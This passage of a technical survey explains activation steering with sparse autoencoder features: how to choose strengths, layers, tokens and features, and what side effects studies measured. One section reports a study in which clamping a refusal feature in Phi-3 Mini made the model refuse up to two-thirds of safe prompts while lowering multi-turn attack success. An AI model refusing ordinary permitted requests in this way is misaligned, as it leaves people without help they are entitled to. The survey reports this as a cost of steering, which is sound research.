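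The theory concerns a simplified model that turns each context into a vector and computes the logits from it with one linear map. It assumes that the model has learned its training data perfectly. Adding the steering vector with strength α then raises the logit of each token *z* by αM(*z*), plus a constant that is the same for every token and so makes no difference. M(*z*) is the token's average log-probability after contexts with the concept, minus its average after contexts without it. If *p*(*z*) is the token's original probability, the new one is

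$$p_\alpha(z) = \frac{p(z)\,e^{\alpha M(z)}}{\sum_{z'} p(z')\,e^{\alpha M(z')}}$$

A token gains probability only while its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. That average rises with α because the edit moves probability towards tokens with a high M. It eventually exceeds the M of nearly every token, so only those with the very highest M keep gaining probability.

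Suppose the model can continue a sentence with one of three tokens. "Bridge" has an M of 2, "tower" has an M of 1, and "the" has an M of 0.

| Strength α | "bridge" | "tower" | "the" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0% | 90.0% |
| 1 | 6.1% | 20.1% | 73.9% |
| 2 | 25.9% | 31.5% | 42.6% |
| 4 | 83.7% | 13.8% | 2.5% |
| 6 | 97.8% | 2.2% | 0.1% |

At a strength of 2, the model often writes about the concept but can still use ordinary words. At a strength of 6, it writes "bridge" nearly every time. The probability of "tower", which also belongs to the concept, peaks at about 32 percent and then falls as the strength increases.

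Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that the probabilities of tokens outside the concept peak at lower strengths than those of tokens inside it, which helps explain why there is a usable range of strengths. Where each peak falls depends on the context, so a strength that works for one prompt can be wrong for another. Their experiments on eleven language models support these predictions. The theory assumes that each context contains only one concept, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

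Another reason strong edits break real transformers is that the model rescales the residual stream before each layer. If the edit is much longer than the original activation, the rescaled input to later layers points almost entirely in the edit's direction. The prompt then has little effect, and the model produces much the same output at every position.

### Beyond the observed range

Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside the range observed in the SAE's training data to get interesting results. They typically tried values between −10 and 10 times a feature's maximum observed activation, and the value needed varied by feature. For example, clamping a transit infrastructure feature to 5 times its maximum made Claude 3 Sonnet mention a bridge. Clamping a feature to around ±100 times its maximum typically made the model produce nonsense, such as the same token repeated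 indefinitely.

They suspect that such large values are necessary because they change only one feature at a time. In ordinary text, a concept usually activates several related features together, so the edited feature has to make up for the others. Their own dictionaries make this plausible. The smallest has a single "San Francisco" feature, which corresponds to eleven narrower ones in the largest, and each of those presumably carries only part of the concept. The L1 penalty may also contribute, because it makes SAEs systematically underestimate activations and so makes the observed maximum too low, although this probably can't account for a factor of five or ten.

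A multiple of the maximum doesn't show how large the edit is relative to the activation. Some studies therefore set the strength as a fraction of the average length of the residual stream at the edited layer. *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (2026), which steers a model's prose between calm and storm, tests eight fractions from 0.05 to 0.5 across 224 configurations. As a check, a language model first rated the coherence of 259 passages from Joseph Conrad's *Typhoon*, which averaged 4.91. It then rated the steered text. Coherence fell as the fraction rose, but high fractions in the middle layers steered best. The eight configurations that the study kept averaged 3.5 for coherence. The model moved more easily from calm to storm than from storm to calm.

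*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the same side effect in a newer and larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, steered towards honesty and compassion. Under uniform steering, the activations moved steadily further as the coefficient rose. At higher coefficients, the output's cross-entropy (a measure of how improbable the text is) also rose, along with the loss of coherence that a judge reported.

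### A strength for each feature

Because features differ so much, many studies test a grid of strengths for every feature, which is slow. In *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024) automated the choice by searching for the strength at which each steering vector raises the model's prediction loss by 0.5. The more sensitive the model is to a vector's direction, the smaller the multiple that vector gets. This method equalizes the harm to the model's predictions across vectors, but it doesn't guarantee that each vector has its intended effect.

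*Look Before You Steer* tested whether the crowding of a feature's decoder direction by neighbours that could add to its effect predicts the necessary strength without running the model. The study selected between 75 and 300 features per setting that were active on unsafe requests and changed the model's output. For each feature, it searched a grid of strengths from 0.25 to 20 to find the lowest that raised the refusal rate on 100 prompts by ten percentage points.

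The prediction was partly right. Features in crowded neighbourhoods tended to need less strength, but the rank correlation varied by model. It was strongest at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, at −0.546. At the same layer of Gemma 2 2B it was −0.288, and the strongest correlation in Llama 3.1 8B was −0.266. The neighbours of easily steered features also pointed about 3.4 times as much towards refusal as the neighbours of hard-to-steer ones, which fits the proposed mechanism.

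The method is a poor way to choose a specific strength, though. In the study, geometry partly separated easy features, which need a strength of 3 or less, from the rest. The probability of ranking a random easy feature above a random hard one was between 0.61 and 0.82, where guessing gives 0.5. But a regression explained almost none of the variation in the strengths themselves, partly because they varied little. Of the 88 features that reached the threshold at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B, 87 needed a strength of 2, 3 or 5, so starting at 3 would usually be close.

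The correlation disappeared at the deepest layer tested in the 2B model, and in Qwen3-8B it was about zero among the features that responded. The refusal counts were also rough, because the keyword test that produced them caught only 57.5 percent of the refusals that an independent judge recognised. The study didn't measure off-target effects, so its results don't show whether a feature that is easy to steer is also safe to steer.

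### Which layer

Templeton and colleagues edited the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet because they expected to find abstract features there. Xie (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference*, edited Gemma 2 models about four-fifths of the way through their layers, reasoning that abstract meanings have settled by then and are easier to separate. Researchers often choose a layer for its SAE rather than for its effect on steering. In a study of refusal described below, the researchers used the sixth layer of their model because the SAE there had a far lower training loss than the SAEs at other layers.

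Late layers seem to be a bad choice because an edit there has few layers left to influence. The results of *Look Before You Steer* fit this. In Gemma 2 9B, only 2 of 75 features failed to reach the refusal threshold at layer 20, about halfway through the model, but 46 of 100 failed at layer 36. In the 2B model, failures rose from 12 of 100 at layer 20 to 27 at layer 22, and at layer 24 the text collapsed. Activations at layer 24 were about 2.5 times as long as at layer 22, and the study scaled its edits in proportion, so the same nominal strength was a much larger push and a strength that works at one layer can't be assumed to work at another.

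### Which tokens, and for how long

Editing every token is the usual practice, but it has a cost in long texts. Xie found that constant steering on mathematics problems often produced strings such as "Since Since Since". Xie's remedy is to begin with a strong edit and let it fade:

$$\alpha_t = \alpha\left(\frac{1}{1+\omega t}\right)^{k}$$

*t* counts the generated tokens from zero, ω sets how soon the decay becomes noticeable, and *k* sets how steep it is. With α = 600, ω = 1 and *k* = 3, the strength is 600 at the first token, 75 at the second and 22 at the third, and it drops below 1 at the ninth. Xie used starting strengths of 600 and 400 for the two Gemma models, and typically rescaled each edited activation to its original length so that the first edits didn't overwhelm later layers. The edit gets the model to begin a step-by-step solution, and the model then continues from its own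 text. Xie compares this to adding one guiding word to the prompt. A decaying edit suits a behaviour that the model can continue unaided, but probably not one that has to be renewed in every sentence.

*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) describes other schedules, including a constant edit on only the first few positions and an edit whose strength declines linearly or exponentially. It also describes rules that adjust the strength to the model's current state. One uses a probe (a simple classifier on the activations) to estimate how strongly the concept is already present, and makes a stronger edit when the estimate is low. Another compares the model's next-token predictions with and without a strong edit, and makes a weak edit if the predictions barely differ.

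An edit can also be applied to a random subset of tokens. Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, combined several SAE features into one direction and decided independently at each token whether to add it. In Llama 3.1 8B, steering half the tokens gave over 95 percent of the toxicity reduction from steering all of them. For fear and sadness, they needed to steer about 70 percent of the tokens to keep at least three-quarters of the effect. For fear, randomly steering half the tokens raised the probability of the emotion about twice as much as a method that, with equal chance, edited either the first 32 tokens of the prompt or none of them.

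In Gemma 2 2B, repetition and perplexity (how surprising the text is to a separate model) both increased as Eshraghi and colleagues steered a larger share of tokens. But they held the strength at each token fixed in these comparisons, so steering half the tokens also halved the total amount of steering. A weaker edit at every token might have preserved as much fluency. The best strength rose as they steered fewer tokens, which suggests that the total amount matters a good deal. They also applied a repetition penalty and other corrections to every steering method, so an edit without these corrections would probably have reduced fluency more than their figures show.

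### What the early cost studies found

Two studies from late 2024 measured how much feature steering damages the rest of a model's behaviour. Both tested models that are now long out of date, so their figures are outdated too, but the same kinds of damage have appeared since.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) reports the effects of steering 29 features of Claude 3 Sonnet related to social bias and political ideology, each at nine strengths between −20 and 20. The researchers measured general ability with two multiple-choice tests, MMLU, which covers many academic subjects, and PubMedQA, which covers biomedical research. Accuracy held up reasonably well between −5 and 5 and dropped sharply beyond that. This range was the same for all 29 features, which surprised the researchers. The earlier Golden Gate Bridge demonstration on the same model used a strength of 10, well outside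 this range if the 2024 strengths are also multiples of each feature's maximum.

Within the range, many features did roughly what their labels suggest. Raising a feature for anti-abortion views from −5 to 5 made the model choose anti-abortion answers 50 percent more often, and raising one for left-wing ideologies made it choose them 47 percent less often. But the features also had off-target effects, sometimes as large as the intended ones. The anti-abortion feature increased anti-immigration answers by 21.6 percent, while a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 3.9 percent. A feature that fires on discussions of gender bias raised the model's gender-bias score by 10 percent and its age-bias score by 13 percent, although it doesn't necessarily fire on text about age.

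The gender bias result also shows how hard it is to predict the direction of an effect from a feature's label. The feature labelled "gender bias awareness" raised the model's measured bias rather than lowering it. The researchers suggest that it made the model dwell on gender, which the test scored as bias.

In the most encouraging result, raising either a neutrality feature or a multiple-perspectives feature tended to lower bias scores in all nine categories of the test. At a strength of 5, the multiple-perspectives feature reduced the overall score by about 3 percent and the age-bias score by 17 percent, with no loss of accuracy on the bias test. These results come from multiple-choice questions with only ten sampled answers each, so the smaller differences may be noise. Anthropic also applied the steering to the user's question, not just the model's answer, which may have changed how the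 model interpreted the question.

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) tried to make Microsoft's Phi-3 Mini safer by strengthening a refusal feature. The researchers asked the model for instructions for a Molotov cocktail and recorded which features were active while it refused. Fewer than 100 features were active on at least two tokens. The researchers then clamped candidates to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose feature 22373, which had the strongest and most consistent effect on refusals. The values 10 and 12 are activations in the SAE's own units, not multiples of the feature's maximum. The edit kept the SAE's reconstruction error in the model's activations, so that error can't explain the damage.

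| Measure | No steering | Clamp to 10 | Clamp to 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Success of multi-turn attacks | 55.9% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| Safe prompts refused (WildGuard) | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

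WildGuard is a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them written to trick the model. At a clamp of 10, the model refused far more of the unsafe prompts, but it also refused two in five of the safe ones. Raising the clamp from 10 to 12 increased refusals of unsafe prompts by about 5 points, but lowered the model's score by 23 points on MMLU and 34 on GSM8K. Guessing on MMLU would give 25 percent, so at 12 the model had lost most of the knowledge the test measures.

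O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's answers to the test questions, so refusals don't explain its lower scores. They conclude that refusal may be more entangled with general ability than people had thought. The cause could also be the particular feature, or an edit too large for this layer, since the study gives detailed results for only one feature in one small SAE. A plain instruction to consider safety did better than steering on several measures. It reduced the success rate of multi-turn attacks to 29.4 percent and left MMLU at 68.0 percent, though it raised refusals of unsafe WildGuard prompts only to 69.5 percent.

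### Newer measurements of off-target effects

In June 2026, Duan measured side effects much more broadly, using 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia-70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Duan added one unit of each feature's decoder direction in many different contexts and measured stability and collateral. Stability is how consistent the direction of the change in the model's logits is across contexts, on a scale from 0 to 1. Collateral is the number of frequently active features in a later layer that change by more than a small threshold, divided by the size of the change in the logits.

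Duan then trained a simple regression to predict both from statistics available before any steering, such as how crowded a feature's neighbourhood is and how directly its decoder direction affects the logits. Duan used the regression to rank new features, then steered in fresh contexts with the ones ranked cleanest and messiest.

| Model | Stability, clean | Stability, messy | Collateral, clean | Collateral, messy |
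|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.486 | 4.010 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.682 | 0.707 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.209 | 0.281 |

Screening helped somewhat. The features rated clean caused about a quarter less collateral change in Llama and were clearly more stable in the two oldest and smallest models. The differences in Pythia's collateral change and in Gemma's and Llama's stability were not statistically significant.

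The low stability scores in the two larger models, around 0.2, are more troubling than the modest success of the screening. The same edit to the same feature changed the output in largely unrelated ways in different contexts, even for features that the regression had rated clean. The small size of the edit may partly explain this. One unit is a tiny change in a model with long activation vectors, and Duan varied the strength only in GPT-2. There, the advantage in stability held at half and at twice the usual strength, but the advantage in collateral shrank at twice the strength.

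The best single predictor also changed from model to model. In GPT-2, it was crowding: features in crowded neighbourhoods disturbed more of the other features. *Look Before You Steer* found that crowded features need less strength, so the features that are easiest to steer may also have the most side effects. Nobody has shown this within one model. The evidence on required strength is strongest in the Gemma family, but crowding was not the leading predictor in Duan's Gemma results.

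Another approach is to train SAEs that cause fewer side effects. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights when training a TopK SAE on Pythia-70M. They steered features at a fixed strength of 5 and had a language model judge whether the text moved towards each feature's description. The success rate rose from 6.3 to 13.0 percent. The penalty eliminated about 90 percent of the dictionary, and they think steering improved because this removed weak or redundant directions that would otherwise interfere. The surviving directions were hardly closer to perpendicular than before, which is evidence against the simplest alternative explanation, that steering improved because the directions overlapped less.

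The gain is smaller than it looks because Jedryszek and Crook left out 115 of the 300 features sampled from the new SAE, all of which lacked a valid description. Counting these as failures would lower the success rate to 8.0 percent. Either way, most features failed at the single fixed strength, which is another reason to tune strength separately for each feature.

### Building a vector from its effects

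One can measure the effects of many steering directions and use the results to construct a better one, instead of accepting a decoder direction and its side effects. Chalnev and colleagues call their version SAE-Targeted Steering (SAE-TS). It applies the SAE to the text that a steered model writes, so it tracks features that are active later in the text rather than in a later layer.

One way to measure a steering vector's effects is to generate many short passages with the vector added and many without it. Each set is then run back through the model up to the SAE's layer, and each feature's activation is averaged over all the tokens in the set. Subtracting the unsteered averages from the steered ones gives a list **y**, with one number per feature, that shows how much more or less active each feature is in the steered text.

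These measurements show that a feature's main effect can be on other features. One feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". Steering with it makes the model write the digits of years. This makes sense because a year often comes next in a date, but someone who wanted text about January wouldn't get it. The largest change was in a feature that is active on 45 percent of tokens and has no clear meaning, so even this sensible effect came with a large unexplained change.

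Chalnev and colleagues measured 50,000 steering vectors in this way and fitted a linear rule to the results:

$$\hat{\mathbf{y}} = \mathbf{v}M + \mathbf{b}$$

Here **v** is the steering vector, M is a matrix with one column for each SAE feature, and **b** is the part of the predicted effect that doesn't depend on which vector one adds. Column *j*, written M*ⱼ*, is the direction that raises feature *j* most for a given length, according to the rule. To target feature *j*, they take

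$$\mathbf{s} = \frac{M_j}{\lVert M_j\rVert} - \frac{M\mathbf{b}}{\lVert M\mathbf{b}\rVert}$$

and scale the result to length 1. The subtracted term is a direction that promotes the features in **b**, which tend to rise under any steering. Removing it should leave more of what is specific to the target.

"Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features" compared SAE-TS with ordinary decoder directions and difference-of-means vectors on nine topics in Gemma 2 2B. A language model rated each text from 0 to 1 for topic and for coherence, and the text's score was the product of the two ratings. At each method's best strength, SAE-TS averaged 0.36, difference-of-means vectors 0.22 and decoder directions 0.13. SAE-TS scored highest on seven topics and slightly below difference-of-means vectors on the other two, Christianity and conspiracies. The gap between SAE-TS and the decoder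 direction was widest for London, where they scored 0.538 and 0.006. The decoder direction produced no mention of London even at high strengths.

A better-targeted edit still requires choosing a strength. The score for weddings rose and then fell as the edit got stronger, and above a strength of 160 the London vector produced text entirely about fashion shows and art exhibitions in London. The tests used passages of only 32 tokens from a model without chat training, so they give little information about long answers or conversations.

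### When a different strength means a different effect

All these methods assume that adding more of a direction produces more of the same effect until the text breaks down. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, November 2026) gives two counterexamples in ordinary language models.

In the first experiment, Hewitt trained a single direction to steer a model towards four different tasks, one of which was to write with negative sentiment. Each task had its own strength, at which the direction steered the model towards that task alone. This would be impossible if a direction stood for one concept and its length for the concept's intensity.

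In the second experiment, Hewitt trained two vectors that each steered well for its own task, but whose sum steered for a third task unrelated to either. People usually expect adding two directions to combine their effects, so that adding a direction for informal style to one for feedback produces informal feedback. Any plan to edit several features at once relies on that expectation.

One objection is that these vectors are artificial. Hewitt found them by gradient descent, which adjusts a vector until it meets a chosen objective, and the space of possible vectors is so large that this method may find one with almost any chosen effect. An SAE's decoder directions are learned from the model's activations, and SAE training doesn't reward a direction for having four effects.

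Hewitt disagrees that SAE directions or difference-of-means vectors are more natural than vectors found by gradient descent. Hewitt argues that averages of activations in a space with thousands of dimensions are strange too, and that vectors found by gradient descent steer better and disturb the rest of the output less. In Hewitt's view, anyone who thinks naturalness matters should define it and show that the definition rules out the counterexamples. Hewitt accepts that such a definition may exist, and that some directions may behave linearly.

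The reply about artificial vectors is still partly right. A vector can steer well without being typical, and Hewitt's experiments show that such directions exist but not how common they are in an SAE's dictionary. SAE-TS is some evidence that linear rules are useful within a moderate range, since a single linear rule was accurate enough to build better vectors for most topics. But anyone who relies on linearity now needs to show that it holds. A test of a feature at twice its maximum is weak evidence about what it does at ten times, and two edits that work separately still need to be tested together.

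## Which features should be chosen for an intervention?

A feature's activation is a poor guide to its effect on the output, so the feature that fires most strongly on a concept may not be the best one to edit. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues compared activation and effect in Claude 3 Sonnet using two unfinished prompts. One was "John says, 'I want to be alone right now.' John feels", with "sad" and "happy" as possible completions, and the other was "Fact: The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", with "Sacramento" and "Albany". They ablated each active feature in turn and measured how far this moved the model's preference between the two completions. This effect had a correlation of 0.12 with the feature's activation and about 0.81 with its attribution, a gradient-based estimate of the effect.

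On the basketball prompt, the ten features whose ablation had the largest effects included eight of the ten with the highest attribution but only three of the ten most active. The California and Los Angeles Lakers features had two of the five largest effects but ranked 97th and 70th by activation. On the other prompt, the most active feature, which responds to a wish to be alone, also had the largest effect. The next two most active features fired on "be" in phrases like "want to be" and on the word "alone", but the second-largest effect came from a feature for sadness.

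Templeton and colleagues call the basketball prompt somewhat cherry-picked. The ranking also depends on the alternative completion used for comparison. Some choices surfaced features broadly related to trivia or geography. They suspect these features only steer the model towards naming a city.

### Attribution

Attribution is an edit multiplied by the output's sensitivity to it. Let *y*(**x**) be some number computed from the model's output, such as the logit of "Sacramento" minus the logit of "Albany", and let **g** be its gradient at the activation **x**, which gives how fast *y* changes with each number in **x**. For a small edit **Δ**,

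$$y(\mathbf{x}+\boldsymbol{\Delta}) - y(\mathbf{x}) \;\approx\; \boldsymbol{\Delta}\cdot\mathbf{g}$$

and the right-hand side is the attribution. An edit that changes feature *i* by an amount δ adds δ**d**ᵢ to the activation, so its attribution is

$$\delta\,(\mathbf{d}_i\cdot\mathbf{g})$$

For ablation, δ is −*f*ᵢ(**x**). For patching, δ is the feature's activation on the other prompt minus its activation on this one. Neel Nanda named the patching version attribution patching in 2023. Templeton and colleagues use the ablation version with the sign reversed, so a positive number means the feature supports the completion.

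The formula shows why features shouldn't be chosen by activation alone. In the earlier example, the three features had activations of 0.8, 0 and 2.0 and decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Suppose the gradient is (2, −1.5).

| Feature | Activation | **d**ᵢ · **g** | Attribution of ablating it | Attribution of adding 3 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 2.0 | −1.6 | +6.0 |
| 2 | 0 | −1.5 | 0 | −4.5 |
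| 3 | 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Feature 3 is the most active, but the output is not sensitive to its direction, so ablating or strengthening it should have no effect. Feature 2 is inactive, so ablating it changes nothing, but adding it would lower *y* considerably. The best feature to ablate can therefore differ from the best feature to steer with, so one has to choose the edit before ranking the features.

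Attribution also takes much less computation than ablation. A single backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the gradient at every token position. This gradient is the same for every feature, so each feature then needs only one dot product. Ablation needs a separate forward pass for every active feature at every position, which comes to 3,000 passes for a 15-token prompt with 200 features active on each token. Templeton and colleagues therefore often used attribution to make a shortlist and then ablated only the features on it.

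The estimate assumes that the output keeps changing at the rate it has at **x**. This is a bad assumption for large edits, since the gradient can change along the way, and where attention is saturated. An attention layer turns scores into weights that add up to 1, and once one token has nearly all the weight, small changes in its score make almost no difference. Suppose that an attention layer splits its weight between two tokens whose scores differ by 6, so the higher-scoring one has a weight of 0.998. If a feature contributes 8 to that difference, removing it cuts the weight to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a fall of only 0.02. A feature can therefore be essential to the output and still have an attribution close to zero. For a better approximation, Templeton and colleagues suggest a variant called AtP\*, which adjusts for this saturation.

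### Input features and output features

Attribution needs a specific output to measure. Arad and colleagues draw a more general distinction between input features, which mainly respond to text that the model reads, and output features, which mainly promote text that it writes. They define a score for each kind.

Both scores start from the set ℓ, the 20 tokens that a feature would promote most if its decoder direction went straight to the end of the model. The logit lens finds these tokens by normalising the decoder direction and multiplying it by the matrix that turns the final residual stream into logits.

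For the input score, they collect between 20 and 100 sentences in which the feature fires strongly and take the token in each sentence where it is most active. If *T* is the set of these tokens, then

$$S_{\mathrm{in}} = \frac{|\{t\in T : t\in \ell\}|}{|T|}$$

A score near 1 means that the feature fires on the same words that its decoder direction points to.

For the output score, they give the model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and add a large amount of the feature, ten times the highest activation of any feature at that point. They then find the token in ℓ that the model now ranks highest. If this token has probability *p* and rank *r* in a vocabulary of |*V*| tokens,

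$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\mathrm{out}} = P_{\mathrm{edited}} - P_{\mathrm{unedited}}$$

The vocabulary is so large that the first factor is close to 1 for any highly ranked token, so the output score is roughly the probability of the feature's best word after the edit. The prompt is neutral so that this word has almost no probability before the edit. Scoring a feature therefore takes a single forward pass, with no need for another run without the edit.

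Two features of Gemma 2 illustrate the difference. A layer 8 feature that fires on the word "primary" has an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. It doesn't steer the text at moderate strengths, and at a high strength it makes the model repeat "school", as if the preceding word had been "primary". A layer 22 feature that promotes forms of the word "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produces a coherent sentence about a girl with messy hair.

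Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B. In the first half of each model, input scores tended to be high and output scores close to zero. In the last third, this pattern was reversed. In the layers between, both scores were low, perhaps because features there do intermediate work that isn't tied to particular input or output words. The few features that scored high on both often promoted a word that tends to accompany their main word. For example, steering with a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses" repeatedly.

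To test whether the output score predicts successful steering, they used each feature to steer generation from 50 short prompts, generated up to 20 tokens, and counted how often tokens from ℓ appeared. Without any selection, the average was about 0.5 to 0.6 appearances per text. Dropping features with an output score below 0.01 removed about 60 percent of them and raised the average by about 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brought the average to 1.1 to 1.4. Keeping random subsets of the same sizes made no significant difference. Features from late layers averaged about 0.8 before any selection by score, and a strict threshold raised that to 1.1 to 1.4 as well, so the score did more than pick out late layers.

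This test is somewhat circular, because a feature gets a high output score by making words in ℓ likely, and the test counts words in ℓ. It shows that an effect on one token after one prompt carries over to longer texts and other prompts, but not that the score finds good features for behaviours with no characteristic words, such as reasoning more carefully. However, Arad and colleagues report that the same filter improved SAE scores on the AxBench benchmark, where a language model judges the text. Their results cover only Gemma 2, SAEs on the residual stream, and interventions on one feature at a time.

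### Why statistics on activations can't settle the matter

Most selection methods are observational. They run ordinary text through the model and look for features whose activations are associated with a behaviour, using correlations, differences in averages or statistical tests. In October 2026, Guo and colleagues proved that such evidence generally doesn't determine what effect an intervention will have.

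The idea of the proof fits in a small example. Suppose that a researcher has two prompts, with activations (1, 1) and (3, 1), and that the model's outputs are 2 and 6. The output could be twice the first number:

$$y = 2x_1$$

But it could also be

$$y = 2x_1 + 10\,(x_2 - 1)$$

since the second number is 1 on both prompts and the extra term vanishes. Every statistic that one can compute from these activations and outputs is identical for the two functions. An intervention that adds (0, 1) to the activation, however, changes the output by 0 under one function and by 10 under the other. Replacing the 10 with another number gives any effect at all, positive or negative.

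Guo and colleagues prove the same for any number of prompts and dimensions. Natural text moves the activations only along certain directions. If the average edit has any component outside the span of those directions, the observations are consistent with any value of the edit's effect. A more sophisticated statistic doesn't help, because it is still computed from the same activations and outputs.

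In their experiments, the typical steering edit had more than 99.9 percent of its length outside the space spanned by the differences between comparable prompts' activations. They compared only prompts with the same task, answer and length, which left at most eleven test prompts in a group. The differences between eleven activations span at most ten dimensions, while GPT-2 has 768 dimensions at each position and the other models have thousands.

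That figure depends on the groups being small, since more prompts would span more directions. If natural activations varied in every direction, the theorem wouldn't apply. The theorem also assumes that the researcher knows the model's function only from the observed outputs. Anyone with access to the weights can compute the gradient, which supplies the missing information for small edits. The result is therefore a reason to compute the gradient before making claims about an intervention.

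### The three parts of the gap

Guo and colleagues also worked out exactly how a prediction based on observation goes wrong. They fitted a linear probe, which here is a regression of the model's output on a feature's score at the last token (the projection of the activation onto the decoder direction). The slope of the probe times the size of the edit gives the change that the probe implies, ρ. They compared it with α, the attribution averaged over prompts, and proved that

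$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e$$

The Stein residual, *s*, arises because the probe measures a slope between prompts, while the effect of an edit depends on the slope at each prompt. Suppose a feature acts like a switch, so that the output is low on some prompts, high on others, and flat around both levels. The probe measures a steep slope, but a small edit to the activations on any one prompt barely changes the output.

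The omitted-variable term *c* arises because a feature rarely changes alone in natural text. Suppose two numbers in the activation are equal on every prompt and the output depends only on the second. A probe on the first has a slope of 1, but changing only the first doesn't change the output. The same term covers edits at token positions that the probe leaves out.

The edit-gradient covariance *e* matters for ablation because the size of an ablation varies from prompt to prompt. For example, a feature might have an activation of 4 on one prompt and 0 on another, while the output's sensitivity to it is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. The average attribution of ablating it is (−4 + 0)/2 = −2, but multiplying the average edit, −2, by the average sensitivity, 0.5, gives −1. The difference between these results, −1, is *e*. When steering adds the same amount on every prompt, *e* is zero.

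### The test on four models

The experiments used one SAE layer in each of GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Guo and colleagues chose features using 7,063 prompts from eleven tasks, including capitals, antonyms and simple addition, and tested them on 1,755 other prompts from the same tasks. The output was the log-probability of the correct answer. To choose features by observation, they used FDFI, a statistical method that ranks features by their importance for the output and accounts for features that vary together.

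| Model | Feature-task pairs in the steering comparison | Attribution as a share of the probe's slope (median) | Ablations with the right sign: gradient | Ablations with the right sign: probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 46 | 4.6% | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 230 | 3.2% | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 457 | 2.8% | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23 | 3.2% | 97% | 35% |

The probes typically overestimated the effect of steering by a factor of 20 to 35. Both *s* and *c* contributed, and each was typically 40 to 90 percent as large as the slope. When Guo and colleagues instead steered by a small amount with the features that had the largest slopes, the slopes were 130 to 400 times too large, but the attributions were almost exactly right.

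The last two columns of the table compare predictions of whether ablating a single feature raises or lowers the probability of the answer. Gradients gave the right sign in 91 to 97 percent of cases and probes in 17 to 35 percent. The probes scored below chance partly because Guo and colleagues count a prediction of zero as wrong, and a probe on the last token predicts zero whenever the feature is inactive there. In GPT-2 and the Gemma models, about a third of the selected features had a real attribution but a near-zero prediction from the probe, and almost all of these were inactive on the last token. Probes that average over positions avoided most of these misses but still overstated the attributions overall.

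A feature that FDFI ranks low can have a larger effect than the one it ranks first. For example, Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the completion of "In Turkey, people commonly speak". FDFI selected 39 features for this kind of question. Ablating its top-ranked feature barely changed the probability, but ablating the 23rd raised it to 0.403, even though this changed the activations only a quarter as much. Attribution, computed with a single backward pass, closely predicted both results. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing the overall results, by a rule that required attribution to do better than FDFI, so it doesn't add to the statistical evidence.

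The broader comparison also favours attribution, though less completely. Attribution's top-ranked candidate had the largest actual response to steering at its maximum observed activation in 16 of 28 combinations of model and task, compared with three for FDFI and one for the probe's slope. Each method also chose up to ten features per task, which were then ablated on new prompts. The sets chosen by attribution had larger effects than those chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe slopes in every model and task. Compared with FDFI's sets, their effects were larger on average in three models and smaller in Gemma 2 2B. These tests suit attribution because they measure the size of the features' effect on the output, which is what attribution selects for. Someone who wants a particular change still has to check that the chosen features produce it.

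The strength of the intervention is a more serious limit. At a feature's maximum observed activation, attribution still had the right sign for nearly all features. At five times the maximum, a common strength in steering, the actual effect per unit differed from the attribution by more than half for most features. The study also scored fixed answers rather than text the models wrote freely, looked at one layer per model, and had only 23 feature-task pairs for Llama. A large attribution also doesn't show that a feature is necessary for a behaviour or is its only cause.

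### Correlation while the model is writing

*CorrSteer* (2025) also chooses features by correlation, but it measures their activations on the tokens of the model's answer, not on the prompt. The model answers a set of questions, and the method records each feature's highest activation in each answer. It then correlates these values with whether the answers were good and takes the features with the highest correlations. It sets the strength of each edit to the feature's average activation on the good answers, so the strength stays within the normal range.

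Features are chosen using the answer's tokens because features active in the prompt may only describe the question. This probably helps, but the evidence is still observational. A feature that fires whenever the model gets a sum right might result from the right answer rather than help produce it.

The method's results show how often features chosen by correlation fail to help. One version uses the most correlated feature in each layer, and another tests those features on separate questions and keeps only the ones that help. In Llama 3.1 8B, 27 of 31 features passed this test for refusing harmful requests, 14 for ambiguous questions about social bias, and five for MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. For the bias questions in Gemma 2 2B, dropping the rejected features raised accuracy from 62 to 66 percent.

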